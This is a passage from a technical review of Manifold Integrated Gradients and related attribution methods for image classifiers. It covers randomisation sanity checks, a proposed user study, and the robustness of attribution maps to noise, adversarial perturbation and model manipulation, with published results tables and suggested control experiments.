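| Nose: brightens by 1 in a single step | s | 0.32s |
| Background: brightens by 0.1 in each step | 0.32s | 0.32s |
| Black fur: brightens by 0.5 in one step, darkens by 0.5 in another | 0.71s | 0 |

On the manifold path, the nose stands out from the background because its change is concentrated in one step, where the noise can't average out. The black fur appears because its value changes and then changes back. The classifier treats all three pixels alike, so the pattern comes entirely from the generator. In Zaher and colleagues' example, the area around the dog's nose does appear before the rest, although they don't show that this explains the nose's attribution.

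The effect disappears if the derivatives stay constant along the path. The nose and background then have the same standard deviation on both paths, and the fur gets zero. The effect on a real classifier depends on how quickly its gradients change from one decoded image to the next.

The generator's influence also explains the shapes in an attribution map better than it explains the map's smoothness. If neighbouring pixels have derivatives with unrelated signs, the map will be speckled even if the generator changes the image smoothly. A clean map needs either gradients that agree between neighbouring pixels or some smoothing. In FRInGe, smoothing improved the scores far more than the unsmoothed metric did. We can't tell from Zaher and colleagues' pictures how much the classifier, the generator and any smoothing applied for display each contributed.

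### Randomising the classifier

Srinivas and colleagues warn that judging maps by their visual quality has led researchers to methods whose striking maps don't depend on the model. They cite *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo and colleagues proposed a parameter randomisation test. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and computes the maps again. If the maps hardly change, they can't show what the network learned.

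Bordt and colleagues use this test to show why alignment isn't enough. A method that returned a random vector from the tangent space would produce structured maps with a φ of 1, but it would fail the test because its output wouldn't depend on the classifier. They conclude that an explanation must relate to both the model and the data.

Martino and Tschiatschek point out that Manifold IG depends on both a classifier and a generator, so the test should change one and keep the other fixed:

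1. Compute the geodesics and their decoded images once, and produce maps with the trained classifier.
2. Give the classifier random weights and compute its gradients at the same decoded images.
3. Multiply these gradients by the same pixel changes, and compare the new maps with the old ones.
4. Repeat this with several sets of random weights.
5. Run the same test on IG and on the straight latent path of Enhanced IG.

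The last step shows whether the geodesic makes maps from different classifiers look more alike than simpler paths do. Manifold IG's paths can be reused across classifiers because they don't depend on the classifier, but paths for Guided IG or FRInGe would have to be recomputed for each one. Zaher and colleagues report no randomisation test.

The result would depend on how the maps are compared. Suppose 20% of pixels change by 1 and the rest by 0.1, and two unrelated classifiers have independent, normally distributed derivatives with mean zero. The correlation between their signed maps is 0, so the method passes. The correlation between the absolute values is about 0.52, because the same pixels change most in both maps. Someone who looks only at brightness may conclude that the maps don't depend on the classifier, even though their signs are unrelated.

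A trained network and one with random weights could also produce similar maps because they share an architecture. A convolutional network with random weights still applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it may respond to edges much as a trained network does. Passing the test is weak evidence too, since a method that adds fresh noise to every map would pass easily.

The original classifier's Manifold IG attributions could also be compared with those of a network trained on random labels. Bordt and colleagues found that even this training makes gradients reflect some properties of the data manifold. If Manifold IG produced an equally clear image of a dog for this network, the clarity would be little evidence that the original classifier had learned to recognise dogs.

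The reverse test keeps the classifier and the photograph the same and replaces the VAE with one trained from a different random start. Any large difference between the maps must then come from the VAE, through the path or the reconstructions it produces.

### Testing whether a clearer map helps people

Perceptual alignment could still be useful if it helped people understand a classifier. To test this, researchers would have to ask people about the classifier's behaviour, which Bordt and colleagues did not do in their study.

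The earlier X-ray example suggests a task. One classifier relies on the lesion and another on the hospital's marker, and participants see maps for both. They then predict how each classifier will label an X-ray that shows a lesion but no marker. Running the classifiers gives the correct answers, so the researchers can compare how often participants are right with IG, with Manifold IG and with no map.

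The researchers should also ask participants how confident they are. People who see a smooth map covering the whole lung might conclude that the faulty classifier is sound, while those who see a speckled map with one bright spot on the marker might predict correctly.

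## Robustness to perturbation and attack

An attribution map is hard to trust if an invisible change to the photograph can move the highlight from a dog's nose to the grass. Zaher and colleagues designed Manifold IG partly to prevent this, and report that its maps change much less than IG's under both small perturbations and deliberate attacks. Their figures show large differences, but these may not be due to the geodesic.

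### Three kinds of stability

"Robustness" can refer to three different properties:

- Stability under random noise: the map hardly changes when every pixel shifts slightly at random.
- Stability under attack: the map hardly changes even when someone chooses a small perturbation to alter it while the prediction stays the same.
- Stability of the prediction: the model's output itself hardly changes.

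A model's prediction can be unstable while its explanation is stable. For F(x) = 1000x, the gradient is 1000 everywhere, so a gradient map never changes, but shifting x by 0.01 changes the output by 10.

An unstable attribution map can still be faithful when the model abruptly changes which feature it depends on. One example is F = max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0). At the input (1, 0.99), x₁ is the larger feature all along the straight line from the baseline, so IG gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. At (0.99, 1), it gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The two inputs are only 0.014 apart and the output is 1 at both, yet the whole attribution moves from one feature to the other. Both maps are correct because the function depends on a different feature in each case.

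Stability under noise is also weak evidence of stability under attack. Zaher and colleagues' images have 110,592 dimensions. If one direction in that space changes the attribution map far more than all others, a random perturbation typically has only about 1/333 of its length in that direction, while an attacker can put the whole perturbation there.

High stability proves little without evidence of faithfulness. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that the least sensitive explanation is a constant map, which explains nothing because it is the same for every input. A VAE-based method can approach this extreme. If a very poor VAE turned every photograph into the same average pet, discarding the original image, Manifold IG would follow the same path each time, return the same map for a given category, and get a perfect robustness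 score.

However, an explanation can become less sensitive without losing information. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging explanations over a small neighbourhood of the input usually lowered both sensitivity and infidelity. Averaging can cancel erratic variation in the map, but averaging over too wide a neighbourhood also removes real differences between inputs.

### Attacks on the explanation

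Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that attackers can change an explanation without changing the predicted category. They tested the plain gradient, IG and DeepLIFT on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. Some attacks pushed the most important pixels down the ranking, some moved the attribution map's centre of mass, and some concentrated attribution in a chosen region. They also tested random noise with the same maximum size per pixel, to separate the effect of a deliberately chosen perturbation from the effect of perturbing the image at all.

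Two indistinguishable copies of a pathology image could both receive the label "malignant" while their attribution maps point to different places. A doctor who used the map to decide where to take a biopsy could be misled, and the unchanged label would give no warning.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) went further and made the map resemble one chosen in advance. In one example, they gave a photograph of a dog the explanation for a photograph of a cat. They attacked six explanation methods, including IG, using 100 photographs for each. The classifications never changed, and the median change in the network's output was only about 0.001.

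Keeping the output constant is a stricter condition than keeping the label. A photograph of a dog can still be classified as "dog" when its score falls from 0.95 to 0.60, but IG's attributions should then change because they sum to a different total. If the score stays at 0.95, the total stays the same and the attack only redistributes it among the pixels. Completeness therefore can't prevent such an attack or help detect it.

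### Why curvature makes gradients easy to move

Dombrowski and colleagues explain these attacks by the shape of the surfaces on which the output is constant. With two features, such a surface is a contour line, like those on a map of hills. The gradient is perpendicular to the contour, so moving the input along a curved contour changes the gradient's direction but not the output.

How fast it turns depends on the curvature. A circular contour of radius R has curvature 1/R. Moving 0.05 along a contour of radius 10 turns the gradient by about 0.3 degrees, while the same movement along a contour of radius 0.1 turns it by about 29 degrees. For surfaces in more dimensions, Dombrowski and colleagues prove the bound

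‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q)

where n is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the largest curvature of the surface near p, and d(p, q) is the distance from p to q along the surface. If the surface folds back on itself, two inputs can be very close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. Their gradients may then differ greatly.

The contours of a ReLU network are made of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. In the simplest case, max(x₁, x₂), each contour has a right-angled corner where the gradient turns by 90 degrees.

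The theorem concerns the plain gradient, but the same mechanism affects IG. If the photograph changes by δ, the image at position t on the straight line changes by tδ. For a smooth model and a small δ, the attribution of feature i therefore changes by approximately

δᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dt + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ t · Σⱼ (∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ) δⱼ dt

The first term reflects the small change in the distance the feature travels. The second contains the second derivatives of F, which measure how quickly the gradient changes.

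Perturbing the photograph shifts each point on IG's straight line in proportion to t, the fraction of the way from the baseline to the photograph, so the points near the photograph move most. A manifold path also has to end near the photograph. Zaher and colleagues attribute IG's vulnerability to the off-manifold images on the straight line, but this explanation requires the gradient to change much faster in the middle of the line than at its end.

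Dombrowski and colleagues propose to reduce the curvature when computing the explanation. They replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus:

softplus(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βx))

A smaller β rounds the kinks more, and the proven bound on curvature shrinks in proportion to β. If the maximum is written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and smoothed with β = 1, IG gives x₁ 0.50 and x₂ 0.49 at (1, 0.99), and the reverse at (0.99, 1). The map now changes by about 0.01 between the two inputs instead of 1.41. But it describes the smoothed function. At (1, 0.99), it credits x₂ with almost half of the output, although a small change to x₂ there has no effect on the original function.

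SmoothGrad has a similar effect, and Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods are closely related for a one-layer network. They also tested attacks that targeted the smoothed explanations directly. Explanations from both methods were still substantially harder to manipulate than unsmoothed ones.

### Maximum sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues define maximum sensitivity as the largest change in the map within a distance r of the input:

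max ‖A(x + δ) − A(x)‖, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

They estimate it by drawing random perturbations and keeping the largest change. Zaher and colleagues report the following values, where lower is better:

| Method | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Blur IG | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Smooth IG | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Manifold IG | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Manifold IG's sensitivity is about a fifth of IG's on pets and between a quarter and a third on flowers. Smooth IG roughly halves IG's sensitivity while using straight paths, so a good part of the improvement does not require a manifold.

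The formula includes no normalisation, so its result depends on the scale of the maps. If IG's maps had a length of 8.7 and Manifold IG's a length of 1.7, a 10% change in each would produce the figures for pets, and the two methods would be equally stable in relative terms. Zaher and colleagues don't report the lengths, the radius r or the number of images.

Completeness fixes the sum of a map's attributions but lets its length vary, because positive and negative speckle cancels only in the sum. Suppose 100 pixels have an attribution of 0.01 each, for a total of 1 and a length of 0.1. Adding speckle of ±0.01 across the whole image, split equally between positive and negative, leaves the total at 1 but raises the length to about 3.3. The noisier map can then change by a larger absolute amount but a smaller amount relative to its length.

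Manifold IG's low infidelity in the same study doesn't settle the matter, because smaller attributions can lower both scores.

### A normalised test of another geodesic method

Martino and Tschiatschek removed the effect of scale when they compared FRInGe with IG. They divided each map by its length and the change in the map by the length of the perturbation. For 64 photographs per network, they drew ten perturbations of up to 0.02 in each input value and recorded the largest result. The table gives the median over the photographs:

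| Network | IG | FRInGe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.0833 | 0.0758 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0917 | 0.1139 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.0829 | 0.1225 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.0900 | 0.1383 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.0381 | 0.1081 |
| VGG-19 | 0.0678 | 0.0665 |

FRInGe, whose path follows the geometry of the model's predictions, was less sensitive to perturbation than IG on only two of the six networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, and both differences were smaller than the spread between photographs. On Inception-v3, FRInGe was almost three times as sensitive as IG. For an input of 299 by 299 pixels, these median sensitivities correspond to a cosine similarity between the original and perturbed maps of about 0.97 with IG and 0.79 with FRInGe in the worst of the ten draws.

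Martino and Tschiatschek conclude that their results don't support a general stability advantage for FRInGe. They didn't measure Manifold IG's sensitivity, and FRInGe has no VAE to clean the input, so this isn't a failed replication. The results do show that a path based on a carefully chosen geometry need not be more stable than a straight line. Ten random draws also can't show how either method would perform against an attacker.

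### Similarity of maps under attack

Zaher and colleagues did test attacks, using the targeted kind that Dombrowski and colleagues introduced. They compared the maps before and after each attack by structural similarity, an index that combines brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical maps:

| Images and network | IG | Smooth IG | Manifold IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, VGG-16 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
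| Pets, ResNet-18 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Pets, InceptionV1 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Flowers, VGG-16 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Flowers, ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Flowers, InceptionV1 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

The order of the methods is the same in every row. Manifold IG ranges from 0.71 to 0.91, Smooth IG from 0.52 to 0.69, and IG from 0.35 to 0.48. This consistency across three networks and two datasets is unlikely to be due to chance.

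However, Zaher and colleagues designed the attacks against IG, so the table compares the targeted method with two that were not targeted. Because Smooth IG averages IG maps, an attack on IG should carry over to it fairly well, but it still scores 0.16 to 0.25 higher than IG. Part of that gain may come from the smoothing itself and part from not being the target. Manifold IG has even less in common with IG, so the attack should carry over less, whether or not Manifold IG's own maps are easy to manipulate.

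Structural similarity can also favour clean maps. The usual version compares two maps in small windows and averages the results, and a window in which both maps are almost black scores close to 1. Two maps that are black over the same 80% of the picture and unrelated elsewhere would therefore score about 0.8. Speckled maps have few black windows, so this raises their scores much less. Comparing each method's maps of unrelated photographs would show how high the method scores when the maps should not be similar.

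### What the VAE removes before the path begins

Manifold IG encodes and decodes the photograph with a VAE before computing any gradients. If the VAE removes the perturbation, the path and the attribution map stay the same, whatever the path's shape. Zaher and colleagues list this denoising among the reasons for their method's robustness.

A rough calculation suggests that denoising alone could account for the whole difference in sensitivity between IG and Manifold IG on flowers, and most of it on pets. Suppose the VAE acts like a projection onto a flat surface, so that random noise keeps about 29% of its length, the same share as the random gradient in the earlier estimate. Suppose also that a map's sensitivity is proportional to the length of the perturbation. Applying IG to reconstructions would then cut its sensitivity to 0.29 times the original value, giving 0.25 on pets and 0.21 on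 flowers. Manifold IG scored 0.17 on pets and 0.21 on flowers.

A real VAE isn't a flat projection, and the part of the perturbation it preserves might affect the map more or less than average, so the calculation can't replace the experiment. It does show that the published figures could arise without any contribution from the geodesic.

Denoising can also hide why a classifier made a mistake. Suppose an attacker changes a dog photograph so that the classifier labels it "cat", and the VAE removes the change. Manifold IG then computes its gradients along a path to a clean picture of a dog. Its map may be almost the same as before the attack, but it can't show what made the classifier choose "cat". The unstable map would be more informative in this case.

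### Controls that would separate the causes

Applying the same attacked photographs to four methods would divide the improvement into parts:

| Method | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|
| IG on the photograph | |
| IG on the VAE's reconstruction | Removal of part of the perturbation |
| Straight latent path | A path on the generator's surface |
| Manifold IG | A shorter path on that surface |

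For pets and VGG-16, the first and last rows already have scores, 0.43 and 0.87. If IG on reconstructions scored 0.80, denoising would explain most of the gap. If it stayed near 0.43 and the straight latent path reached 0.85, most of the improvement would come from keeping the path on the generator's surface, and the geodesic would add little. Zaher and colleagues include the straight latent path in their example maps but not in their sensitivity or attack results.

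The comparison should use one classifier throughout. The paper's classifier was trained on reconstructions, so its gradients may be less steady on photographs, which would put the first row at a disadvantage. Repeating the test with a classifier trained on photographs would show how much this matters. The attribution maps should also be scaled to the same norm before their sensitivity is measured.

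These controls would explain the existing results, but they wouldn't show how well Manifold IG withstands an attack designed against it. Testing that requires an attacker who accounts for the encoder, the path and the generator as well as the classifier. Such an attacker has less freedom, because only changes that the VAE preserves can affect the map. But the encoder is itself a neural network and may respond sharply to small changes in its input. The geodesic is another weakness, since a slight shift of an endpoint can switch the shortest path from one side of a hill to the other. Kim and colleagues caution that their VAE-based method depends on the quality of the image generator. Manifold IG has the same dependence, which gives an attacker another component to exploit.

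An attack on a geodesic explanation could fail because it needs too much computation, even if the explanation is unstable. Computing a single geodesic can take hundreds of iterations, and an attack may have to evaluate many attribution maps. Attacking the straight latent path first, which takes less computation, and then checking whether the result carries over to the geodesic would help to show whether computation or stability caused the failure. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that new attacks could target their method.

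### Attacks that change the model

An attacker who controls the classifier can change its explanations without altering the image. Anders and colleagues, who hid a biased loan model's use of gender, also manipulated the explanations of image classifiers. They trained a second network to give nearly the same outputs as the first but explanations in the shape of the number 42. Accuracy changed by only about 0.2%, and the structural similarity between the new maps and the target was around 0.8. A single altered network worked against the plain gradient, gradient times input and IG.

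A VAE can't remove this kind of manipulation, because the input contains no perturbation. A path on the manifold isn't a sufficient defence either, because the attributions still depend on derivatives in directions off the manifold.

Projecting the explanation onto the manifold's tangent does remove those derivatives. Anders and colleagues also trained networks specifically to manipulate the projected maps, which proved considerably more robust than the unprojected ones. Manifold IG still needs this type of test, in which the attacker knows the defence. However, estimating the tangents with an autoencoder took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.
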